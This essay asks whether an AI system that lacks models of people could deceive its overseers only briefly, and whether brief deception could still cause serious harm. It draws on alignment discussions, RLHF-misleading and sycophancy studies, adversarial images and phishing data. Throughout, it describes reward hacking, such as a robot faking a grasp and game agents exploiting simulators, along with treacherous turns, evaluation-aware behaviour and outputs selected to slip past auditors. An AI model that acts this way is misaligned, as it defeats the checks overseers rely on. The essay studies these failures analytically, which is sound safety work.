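# Whether a Short-Lived Deception of Human Overseers Is Enough for Catastrophe

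## What is the argument that AI without models of people can deceive only briefly?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns a possible future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A recurring worry is that an AGI could pass every check people set for it and still do something they would never have allowed. An AI system's overseers are the people or institutions that check its outputs and can reject them or stop the system, such as an engineer who reads a program before running it or a regulator who can order a shutdown. Overseers need true beliefs about what the system has produced, and deception gives them false ones. Deception here means causing people to hold a false belief through a signal that persists because it has that effect, whether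 or not anything intends it.

Developers find it very hard to write down what people want, so most methods for making advanced AI safe have the system infer it from what people say, do and approve of. The system then contains a human model, meaning information about how people think, judge or react that it can use to predict them. A minority of researchers would rather build advanced AI without human models, partly because a system that can predict people is better able to mislead them. Their proposal suggests the more ambitious idea that a system with no knowledge of people might be able to mislead them only with fixed tricks, which would stop working as soon as people caught on.

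### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine developers who want an AGI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. The developers think the system is probably safe but are not sure, so they run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data about a made-up city. They then try data about stranger made-up cities to see how it handles the unfamiliar. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should now run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

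Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether developers can trust their own approval of an AI system's transit designs depends heavily on whether the system has a human model. The developers have only their own judgement to test the designs with, and no independent measure of whether a design gives the city what its people would want on reflection. If the system knows a great deal about transit and nothing about the developers, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If the system also knows what the developers tend to approve of, its designs will partly suit the city and partly suit the developers, and wherever those two aims differ, the developers have to worry that a design suits them rather than the city.

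The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the designs a system might produce are good, and that every good design looks good to the auditors. If one bad design in ten also looks good, then about 91 per cent of the designs that pass the audit are good (0.5 divided by 0.55). If the system knows the auditors well enough that eight bad designs in ten look good, the figure falls to about 56 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.9), even though the auditors are just as careful.

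Kumar and Garrabrant say the developers need an independent audit. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them, meaning that each tells you more about the other, so the audit adds less. They compare this to preparing for a test. If a student studies the material, the score reflects knowledge of it, but if the student studies past papers, the score increasingly reflects skill at passing tests as it rises. They concede that removing the human model does not fully solve the problem, since developers who keep rejecting and debugging bad designs will tend to end up with designs that fool them, but they think this pressure is weaker.

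Their other main worry is bugs. A team might have a sound theory of safe AGI and still implement it wrongly, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that the resulting mistakes did not depend on information about people. They say a faulty system might, for example, break into supposedly secure systems, hide its activity or manipulate people outright, against its overseers' wishes. They write that such tasks are "much easier" with a good psychological model of humans, which a system can use to infer what mistakes its overseers might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to its actions. They add that a system with accurate models of people is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that uses those models for manipulation.

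"Much easier" implies that deception is harder without a human model, but leaves open how hard it is, how often it would succeed and what it could achieve. Kumar and Garrabrant also have reasons for avoiding human models that would hold even if everything said about deception were wrong. They think a system that accidentally pursues the exact opposite of its objective would do less damage if the objective was something abstract, like solving puzzles, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be capable of suffering.

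*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, describes an older, related proposal. Designers would prevent an AI from modelling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows, partly to keep it from manipulating its programmers. The entry suggests that such an AI might still be extremely good with material objects and technology. A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness for safety. The commenter also thinks that a system that becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble some other way. The second objection seems more serious to me.

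 Keeping knowledge of people out of a system limits its means and leaves its aims as they were.

### How people learn not to be fooled

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have a suite of cognitive mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. Epistemic vigilance covers the mental and social habits people use to check whether a source and its claims deserve belief. Sperber and colleagues reason that a speaker's interests rarely match a listener's exactly and lying often benefits the speaker, so listening would soon stop being worthwhile if people had no defence against deception. Since people communicate so much, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

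Vigilance need not feel like suspicion. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still keep half an eye on everyone's path, and watch more closely when somebody seems absent-minded or aggressive. Listeners check whether a speaker is competent and means well, and even three-year-olds take an informant's past accuracy into account. Listeners also compare what they hear with what they already believe about the subject. Institutions do the same on a larger scale when courts cross-examine witnesses or journals send papers out for review.

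The most useful example from Sperber and colleagues is that vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to an individual's calls after it has repeatedly raised false alarms. The researchers suspect that the monkeys treat the calls as noise, rather than understanding them and then rejecting them. If so, the example supports the argument that follows even better, because a repeated false signal can stop working on an audience that doesn't know anyone is misleading it.

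It is less certain how far this applies to machines, because Sperber and colleagues were writing about people and called several of their own assumptions speculative. Vigilance against lying, as they describe it, involves working out what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and that skill is of little use against a system that has no intentions. Overseers of such a system would have to rely on its track record and the content of its output.

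### The argument in four steps

Together, these ideas yield the argument that AI without models of people is safer because it is limited to tricks that fail once people learn. We will call this the vigilance argument. An exploit is one fixed way of misleading people that works until they learn to recognise it. The window is the time from an exploit's first success until people detect and stop it. The strongest version of the argument runs as follows.

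1. A system without human models cannot track what its overseers know.
2. Overseers learn from being deceived.
3. So each exploit soon fails.
4. Serious harm needs deception that lasts.

So the system is safe.

Suppose the transit system's designs look cheap because the heavy maintenance costs fall just after the thirty years that the city's reviewers examine. The reviewers approve a design or two before somebody works out the costs for year thirty-one, and from then on they check the later years of every design. A system with a good model of the reviewers could predict this and move the costs somewhere they still do not look. A system without one cannot tell that anything has changed, so its designs keep hiding costs in the same place, and the reviewers keep finding them and no longer approve the designs.

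This argument is a reconstruction. Kumar and Garrabrant make the comparative claim about ease and say that their arguments are "not intended to be decisive"; they do not appeal to people's capacity to learn or offer any guarantee. The reconstruction is useful because the comparative claim is too weak to certify that a system is safe. Someone who wants to run a powerful system on the grounds that it knows nothing about people needs to explain why the deceptions it could still carry out would not matter, and steps 2 to 4 are an attempt at that explanation.

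### Does oversight teach the system about people?

Two years after the post, Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed it at length with Rohin Shah, of the AI company DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah at one point came close to the vigilance argument. He would argue for an AI that works only on science and engineering on the grounds that it is not really thinking about people, and so could not carry out a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. He said a successful treacherous turn requires a model of people. He mostly accepted this for systems somewhat smarter than people.

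Shah did not accept this argument for much more capable systems. A system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn against them. Shah found the science-only approach far more frightening than the alternatives once he imagined scaling it up without limit. Garrabrant replied that he did not want anyone to rely on it forever.

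The objection that bears most directly on step 1 concerns oversight. Feedback on results can contain almost no information about people. For example, a predicted protein shape either matches the laboratory measurement or doesn't. But when a person reads how a system reached its answer and marks the reasoning as good or bad, the marks carry a good deal of information about that person, and the system will learn it. Garrabrant raised this point, and Shah, who admitted he had not appreciated it beforehand, stated it most clearly. In his written summary of the conversation, Shah called it the main counterargument to avoiding human models, since human oversight of a system's reasoning might make the system much safer. He guessed that process feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (a number he said he had made up) but add perhaps one per cent to a sales or marketing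 system, which would already contain a lot of it.

This makes steps 1 and 2 harder to reconcile than they look. Overseers who learn from a deception will want to correct the system, and if they do so by further training, the system can learn from each correction what they have noticed. For example, if reviewers mark down every design with heavy costs in year thirty-one, the system learns something about the reviewers.

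Garrabrant replied that there are two different kinds of risk. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may reason in ways that nobody understands, while one that learns from human guidance may model people so closely that nobody can tell honest help from manipulation. He would not say which was worse, but he said that researchers had neglected the approach without human models. He wanted people to pursue both approaches because neither satisfied him.

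He had also changed his mind about why human models are dangerous. He now cared most about whether overseers could look inside a system and recognise what it was doing. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort they might learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of their telling a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that does so to manipulate them. This supports step 1 better than hoping that the system never learns anything about people, because overseers would check for human models and could stop the system when they found one. But by his own account the tools for the check did not exist, and the argument no longer depends on people learning from being fooled.

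In the discussion afterwards, one participant asked about reasoning about agents in general. A system that knows nothing about human psychology might still work out that some agent is running it, and attack that agent. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less so than thinking about humans, and said he did not know whether a powerful system could do without it. Shah would forbid such reasoning too, which means step 1 applies to fewer systems.

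### Which systems the argument could cover

Shah's example of superhuman science without human models was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that its developers trained it on amino acid sequences and on structures that laboratories had determined. Such data contain very little from which a model could learn how a structural biologist reasons or what she would overlook. The same is true of the data behind a newer model, ESMC, which Biohub (2026) released in May 2026. ESMC is a language model, but its developers trained it on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Whether step 1 has a chance of being true depends more on what a model learns from than on how its developers build it. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly wrote that an AI trained in a computer-generated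 virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

Many cases fall between these, including the transit system. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a network for people to ride on is hard even to specify without modelling people, and that puzzles reflect whoever set them. A general scientific AI with no human model would be a more interesting test than AlphaFold, but Shah said he would probably bet against anyone managing to train one, because it is so much easier to learn reasoning from humans.

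The argument does not apply to systems that learn from human text, including the chatbots and agents that most people now mean by AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the leading models match people on many tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, though small changes to a test's format can disrupt their performance. It also describes experiments in which Zhu and colleagues found that two fairly small models represented a protagonist's false belief in their internal activity, separately from the truth. When the researchers altered that activity, the models' answers about beliefs changed. This is a human model in the plainest sense, because the system holds information about a person's mind and uses it.

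Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested something closer to oversight. They had language models and people play an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned less, but all three improved when the prompt asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing, and GPT-4.1 then reached the human level. Only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, so the gains did not all come from predicting the employer accurately. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 also adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to match its opponent's sophistication, and it did better than the human players.

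An algorithm that inspects employees is very different from a suspicious engineer, and the results do not show that these models can fool such an engineer for long. But they are enough to refute step 1, which requires that a system be unable to track its overseers at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that leading models are beginning to show reliable signs of situational awareness, which lets them produce different outputs in evaluation than in deployment.

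That leaves narrow scientific systems, and perhaps some future general ones that their developers manage to keep ignorant of people. Steps 1 to 3 may well hold for these systems, and if they do, any deception will be brief. But those steps don't limit what can happen before the deception ends. Only step 4 does, through the claim that serious harm requires lasting deception, and the main question is whether that claim is true.

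## How can a system that does not model people deceive them at all?

Deception does not require an idea of what the victim believes. Human liars usually have one, but animals without any such idea deceive one another all the time, and biologists have a definition of deception that covers them. A system that does not model people might therefore still deceive them, so the question of how much harm a brief deception could do applies to it too.

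### Signals that persist because they mislead

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, apply that definition to machines. A sender produces a signal that leads a receiver to form a belief and act reasonably on it, which benefits or could benefit the sender. The belief must also conflict with the sender's own. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out intention because nobody can yet establish whether a model intends anything, but experimenters can measure whether a signal changes beliefs and who gains.

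The condition about the sender's own belief is hard to apply to an insect, and perhaps to a program that designs railways. Without that condition, the definition still has its causal part, which requires that the signal produce a false belief and persist because it produces that belief.

The spotted predatory katydid, an Australian insect that eats cicadas, shows how little a deceiver needs to know about its target. A male cicada of the kind it hunts sings until a female answers with a click of her wings, then goes to her. Marshall and Hill (2009), in *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid*, found that the katydid clicks back with a female's timing, on average 58 milliseconds after the cue in his song, and seizes him when he arrives. They observed katydids responding to the songs of 26 cicada species, and for 22 of them, most of the clicks were correctly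 timed. Several of the species live only in New Zealand or the United States, so no katydid of this kind had ever encountered them.

Marshall and Hill think a few general rules explain this. In most of these cicadas, the female answers a short burst of sound that stops abruptly, so a katydid that clicks after abrupt stops will respond correctly to most species, including unfamiliar ones. It will also make mistakes. The katydids sometimes answered the sounds of coins and keyboards, and with the recorded song of one New Zealand species they clicked in the right place once in 25 attempts.

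Evolution fitted the katydid's rule to cicadas because katydids that clicked at the right moment ate better. The rule therefore contains information about cicadas, but the katydid cannot use that information to work out what a suspicious cicada will do next. Much the same thing can happen to an AI system during development.

### Is deception without intent only error?

A sceptic could object that a system with no intentions only makes mistakes, and that a mistake does not become deception when somebody believes it. Chen and colleagues address this problem for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce when they lack the facts. By their account, an invented citation that happens to impress a reader is still an error. They would call it deception if it met three observable criteria: the false signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, it recurs in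 similar situations, and it demonstrably changes what people believe and do.

The transit system's hidden maintenance costs show why this distinction is useful. Reviewers examine costs over thirty years, and ordinary costing errors would fall both within that period and after it. Suppose reviewers sent back every design with an error they could see, and as a result nearly all the remaining errors fall just after year thirty. Those errors would then remain because the reviewers did not look that far ahead.

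The sceptic is right that misleading reviewers once, by accident, is only an error, because it fails the test of recurrence. But the reviewers still approve the bad design, so the objection doesn't help anyone who relies on the vigilance argument.

### Selection by approval

Repeatedly rejecting and debugging designs creates pressure towards designs that fool the auditors, even if the system has no model of people. Faults that the auditors can see are removed, but faults they miss survive because nobody has a reason to repair them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this pressure outer-loop optimisation in *Thoughts on Human Models*. The loop is "outer" because the developers' checking and repairing happens outside the system.

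As an invented example, suppose the first version of a system has twenty faults that auditors can see. Each repair has a 90 per cent chance of removing the fault and a 10 per cent chance of only moving it to where the auditors do not look. After twenty repairs the auditors find nothing wrong, but on average two faults remain, and the chance that at least one remains is about 88 per cent. This happens even though the developers were conscientious and the system learned nothing about them.

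Kumar and Garrabrant consider this weaker than what happens inside a system that models humans. Such a system can check thousands of candidate designs against its prediction of what people will approve before anyone sees one, whereas the outer loop runs only once per audit. That seems right when people do the auditing. Developers who automate their audits and run them thousands of times would lose much of the advantage of leaving out a human model.

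The best-known case of selection by approval comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a training method that the company developed with DeepMind's safety team. An evaluator watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that came closer to the goal. An algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to score well on it. In one task, the robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead it held its hand in front of the object, which from the camera's position looked like a grip. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such surprises, the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and could not tell that the robot had not grasped the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier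 to judge.

The robot hand is not a pure case of outer-loop optimisation, because the fitted reward function was a small model of what evaluators approve, and Kumar and Garrabrant count models of approval as human models. But this model captured very little about people. It learned only from evaluators' choices, and the same method taught another simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 of them. A slightly higher score for clips in which the hand lines up with the object is enough to produce the trick. No part of the system has to represent a camera, an eye or a false belief.

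Recent evidence on outputs that developers optimise for approval comes almost entirely from language models. These do model people, so the evidence shows the selection pressure but not how a system that does not model people would respond to it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, usually by means of a second model fitted to their choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also analyses a simpler procedure, in which developers draw several answers from a model, score them all and return the best. The more answers they draw, the higher the returned answer tends to score. If the highest-scoring answers agree with users' false beliefs more than the average answer does, drawing more answers gives the user more false agreement, even though the model that wrote them has not changed.

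People reward such agreement, but mostly modestly, and how much depends heavily on who is judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers in three large sets of human choices. In one set, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second set and 1.5 in the third, and in all three it was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while paid annotators from five countries slightly disfavoured it. This pressure can still matter in practice. *Position* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models overly flattering.

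Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Those models were using information about a particular person, which goes beyond selection and which a system that does not model people could not do.

### Flaws that the checker shares

A system can also mislead its checkers because both rely on the same faulty source. For example, a program might design aircraft parts using a simulator that underestimates metal fatigue in the cold. The program searches for the lightest part that passes. It tends to choose parts whose weakness the simulator misses, because these can be lighter than any safe part. An inspector then tests the chosen part on the same simulator, and it passes again. The inspector now believes the part is sound and has what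 looks like two pieces of evidence for it.

If the program's method and the inspector's method each missed one dangerous part in ten, and their mistakes were independent, one dangerous part in a hundred would get past both. If they shared the simulator and therefore every mistake, one in ten would get past both. Kumar and Garrabrant want people to audit AI systems independently, and avoiding human models removes one reason audits fail to be independent. It doesn't stop a system and its auditors from relying on the same simulator, dataset or textbook.

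CycleGAN, an image system that Dharna and colleagues discuss, came close to deceiving people without modelling them. Its task was to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs, while a second network checked whether the maps looked real. A map holds far less detail than a photograph, so perfect reconstruction should have been impossible. CycleGAN hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that a human viewer could not see and that the checking network, at least at first, could not see either. A roof that looked plain grey on the map came back with its pattern of black dots intact. The training signals came from networks and from comparing photographs, yet a person looking at the map would have believed it was only a map.

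The closest experiment with human checkers is controversial. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in a pilot study that programming students ran only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. They therefore trained a language model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, so that the training signal had the same weakness as the students' checks. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after it was trained, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent.

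In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to game. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a post of the same title, they add that they do not doubt the general point that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is a good illustration of how a checker and a training signal can share a flaw, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

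### Tricks that carry over from machines to people

An input built to fool one system can also fool another, so a system can mislead people without testing anything on them. Researchers can compute a slight change to a photograph that makes a neural network take a dog for a cat, and the altered photograph often fools other networks too. People had seemed immune, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that such changes also shift human judgements.

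In three of their experiments, with between 389 and 396 participants each, people saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose which looked more like a particular thing, such as a cat. The researchers had computed the alterations against six neural networks, with a limit of between 2 and 16 steps per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. People chose the copy that the networks predicted three to seven percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, one copy was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's choices changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the more distorted picture.

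The effect on people was small. With the smallest alterations in that experiment, people chose as predicted on 52 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A neural network that had not been used to compute the alterations chose as predicted on 85.3 per cent. Participants who classified a single altered image also made few errors, so the alterations influenced people's choices when they had little other basis for choosing, but did not make them see a cat.

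*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports far larger effects. The researchers altered pictures using networks whose training had included deliberately misleading images, which makes a network harder to fool. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. About 90 per cent of their answers no longer named the original category, although random changes of the same size do not affect people's judgements. When the researchers aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against about 11 per cent by chance. Alterations computed with ordinary networks had no such targeted effect. The researchers used no data from human subjects to make the images.

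It is debatable whether these networks lack a model of people. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the layer they had added to imitate the blurring of the human retina was not essential, and that networks built quite unlike the visual system influenced people at least as well as networks inspired by it. They conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle regularities in natural images. However, people took the photographs and chose the labels, so the networks learned something about how people sort the world. That is much less than knowledge of how people reason, but a system trained only on protein structures would not have even that, so there is less reason to expect its tricks to work on people.

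Transfer is also unreliable. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of these hardened networks confidently disagree, and asked 60 people what they saw. The networks' answers matched an individual's choice between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, which is chance, while the majority view of other people matched it at least 85 per cent of the time. Seventeen other hardened networks averaged 67.3 per cent on the same images, still below the human figure.

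A system without a human model could therefore not know in advance which of its outputs would fool anyone. It could still fool someone by luck, and an occasional success is enough to begin an exploit. None of these experiments involved approving a plan or trusting a source, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether image changes could affect something like perceived trustworthiness.

### What happens when people catch on

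Selection, shared flaws and transfer each give a system a signal that suits human weaknesses, even though the system cannot tell what those weaknesses are. The signal can work the first time people see it, but because the system does not model people, it does not respond when the signal stops working. Placing a hand in front of the camera no longer fooled evaluators once they could judge depth, but a system that had finished training would have kept doing it.

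That holds only while the system stays as it is. Dharna and colleagues report that software agents in the computer game StarCraft II, rewarded for damaging enemy units, learned to let the enemies' shields grow back so that they could damage them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the game simulator. The agents did not need to understand the researchers, because further training was enough to find the new exploit. Developers who retrain after every exploit may get a new one in its place.

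## How long does an exploit work before people learn?

Step 2 of the vigilance argument holds that overseers learn from being deceived, and step 3 holds that each exploit therefore soon fails. Both are probably right when a system repeatedly tries the same exploit on the same people. But "soon" could mean an afternoon or a year, and the argument doesn't let us tell which.

Before an exploit stops working, somebody has to notice that something is wrong and warn everyone else it could mislead, and then people have to stop it. Suppose twenty cities use the same transit system, and in March a reviewer in one of them works out the maintenance costs for year thirty-one. The other cities hear about it at a conference in June, and the last of them changes its checks in September. For six months after the reviewer found the problem, other cities could still approve bad designs.

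### What learning can't remove

Let p be the chance that an exploit works the first time a system uses it. Suppose that after each use people get better at recognising it, so that its chance of working falls by a fraction L. It then works on the second use with chance p(1 − L), on the third with chance p(1 − L)², and so on. Over unlimited uses, the expected number of successes is

p + p(1 − L) + p(1 − L)² + … = p/L

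If p is 30 per cent and people learn slowly, with L at 10 per cent, the exploit succeeds three times on average. If L is 50 per cent, the average falls to 0.6. Steps 2 and 3 amount to the claim that L is large.

That claim can be true without protecting anyone from the first use. Perfect learning means L = 1, so p/L is just p, the exploit's chance of working before anyone has learned anything. To lower p, people have to act before the first use, for example by auditing the system with an independent method. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that deception is easier with a human model is partly about p, which is one reason it may be worth more than the stronger argument built on it.

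The model makes assumptions that favour the overseers, namely that somebody can still learn after each success and that news of each use arrives before the next one. If a system shows the same misleading output to 1,000 people on the same morning, none of them can learn from the others first, so with p at 5 per cent about fifty will believe it.

A system could also have more than one exploit. Suppose selection by approval has left twenty in a system's outputs, each with a 5 per cent chance of working on first use, and people learn perfectly, so each can be tried only once. If the exploits are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 64 per cent, even though a reviewer assessing them one by one would judge each unlikely to work.

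Assuming that attempts are independent is pessimistic, because overseers who catch one trick may get better at catching others. If each attempt lowers the chances of all later exploits by a tenth, the 64 per cent falls to about 36. If each attempt halves them, it falls to about 10. If the first attempt teaches people to catch all the rest, it falls to 5, the chance that the first attempt works. Exploits that depend on the same human weakness also tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds but means that more succeed when any does.

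So a lot depends on how well people carry a lesson from one trick to the next.

### Does being fooled once help with the next trick?

The best evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a link or hand over a password. Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an unusually careful version of this at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Its security staff randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee about one fake email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different messages. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either static or interactive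 and either general or about the email that had fooled them.

On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The message mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. In the first month 9.7 per cent of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once.

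This is close to a real-life version of the twenty exploits. The emails had an average click rate of about 13 per cent. If every click had been independent, nearly two-thirds of the staff would have clicked at least once over the eight months. The actual share was a little lower, as one would expect if some people are more prone to click than others. Learning from earlier emails did little to reduce it.

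One could fairly object that these employees hardly tried to learn. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, though Ho and colleagues point out that people who finish lessons may also be more careful with email. An engineer whose job is to check an AI system's work would presumably spend more than ten seconds on a mistake. The trial also provides little evidence about how quickly people learn to spot one fixed trick, since only about a quarter of the staff received any email twice, and then six months apart. It is evidence against expecting that learning to spot one exploit helps people much with others, but it has little bearing on step 3.

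In an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that voluntary training did not improve later detection. In the group that received training, 801 people fell for two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group that did not.

Records from one university are harder to reconcile with step 2. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns that reached 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Most of this gap arose because some people are generally more prone to clicking. After the study adjusted for this, clicking on one email (and seeing the lesson that followed) still seemed to make a person between 1.4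 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. The effect was larger when the two emails used similar persuasive cues, where one would expect a lesson to help most.

Hydari and colleagues suspect that people who make a mistake without consequences become bolder. Lessons that dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, or that pressed staff to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect. The study was not a randomised trial, and its emails had similar cues but were not identical, so it does not show that people would keep falling for the same trick. It does suggest that people need more than the experience of being fooled to learn. An overseer who approves a bad design and hears about it in an automated message, with no bridge closed and no budget cut, may learn as little as these employees did.

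### Who notices first?

All of this assumes that someone discovers the deception. In *The Evolution of Testimony*, Michaelian (2013) criticises Sperber and colleagues' account of epistemic vigilance. He accepts that people look out for deception, but thinks they rarely catch it. In experiments, people can tell lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Many also look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, 35 found no relationship, five found that liars look away more and six found that truth-tellers do.

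Michaelian also reexamined the experiments with children that Sperber and colleagues had cited. The children distrusted a puppet after an experimenter told them it was a liar, or after they had watched it give wrong answers. This shows that children use evidence about a source when they have it, but not that they can discover an unreliable source for themselves. Michaelian concludes that people can mostly rely on what others tell them because most speakers are honest most of the time, and that listeners' vigilance adds only a little.

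The criticism weakens steps 2 and 3 less than it may seem to. Those steps need people to stop trusting a source once they have evidence against it, and the children did that. Experiments on spotting liars face to face also have little bearing on a railway design, because its reviewers have to check its content. Michaelian's positive claim, that people usually avoid being deceived because others are honest, is a more serious problem. If it is right, people's good record so far is poor evidence of how they would cope with outputs that developers have unwittingly selected for hiding faults.

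Sperber's reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. Even if that is right, it doesn't help much here. Vigilance can discourage a liar who expects to be caught, but a system without a model of humans has no expectations about its overseers, so it will produce its misleading output whether or not anyone is looking.

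Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but argues that their vigilance does not reliably track the truth. People might therefore learn the wrong lesson, a possibility the model leaves out. Reviewers who approved a bad transit design with beautiful drawings might become suspicious of beautiful drawings and still not look at year thirty-one. Their behaviour would have changed, but L would still be close to zero.

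Exploits by today's general AI systems may be getting harder to notice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### A day for a phishing site

Nobody has measured how long a deception by a system that has no model of humans lasts. The closest measurements are of attacks that people run, and the best of these are of phishing.

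Fake login pages often load logos and other files from the real company's website, so the company can see people visiting the fake. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (*Sunrise to Sunset*, 2020) used this to follow attacks on the customers of one large financial company for a year, and recorded 4.8 million visits by victims. The average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last.

For the average attack, the three parts of the window looked like this.

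- Noticing took nearly nine hours from the first victim's visit, and by then 62.73 per cent of the victims had already come. Ordinary users were no quicker. The first report from a recipient arrived on average 9.62 hours after the emails started going out.
- Warning was fairly fast once it began. Web browsers show an alert when someone opens a page on a list of known fakes. An hour after detection the attacks were about 72 per cent as effective as before, and after two hours about 44 per cent. The alerts took roughly seven hours to reach their full effect.
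- Stopping took longest to finish. Victims kept arriving for about twelve hours after detection, some of them from old emails still sitting in their inboxes.

At least 7.42 per cent of the visitors the company could identify suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after visiting the page. For most of them, the deception ended before the theft. Ending the deception protects people who have not yet been fooled, but does not by itself help those who have.

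The attacks were also far less equal than the average suggests. The largest tenth accounted for 89.13 per cent of victims, and one campaign ran on a single hijacked web domain for 259 days. When Oest and colleagues reported such sites, the attackers had often moved to a new address on the same server before the old one appeared on blocklists. The attackers were watching the defences and responding to them, which a system without a model of humans could not do, according to the vigilance argument.

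Newer data seem to support step 3 strongly. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses across many brands from the moment each appeared in a shared industry database. Half were gone within 5.46 hours, although the average was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. Sites that hardly changed their appearance had a median life of 1.93 hours, compared with 17 days for sites that changed it more than 100 times, which suggests that changing tricks last longer than fixed ones.

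But Lee and colleagues checked each site every thirty minutes, so a site had to stay up for about two days before they could count more than 100 changes. Some sites therefore had high counts because they survived longer, and the benefit of changing is probably smaller than the gap between two hours and 17 days suggests.

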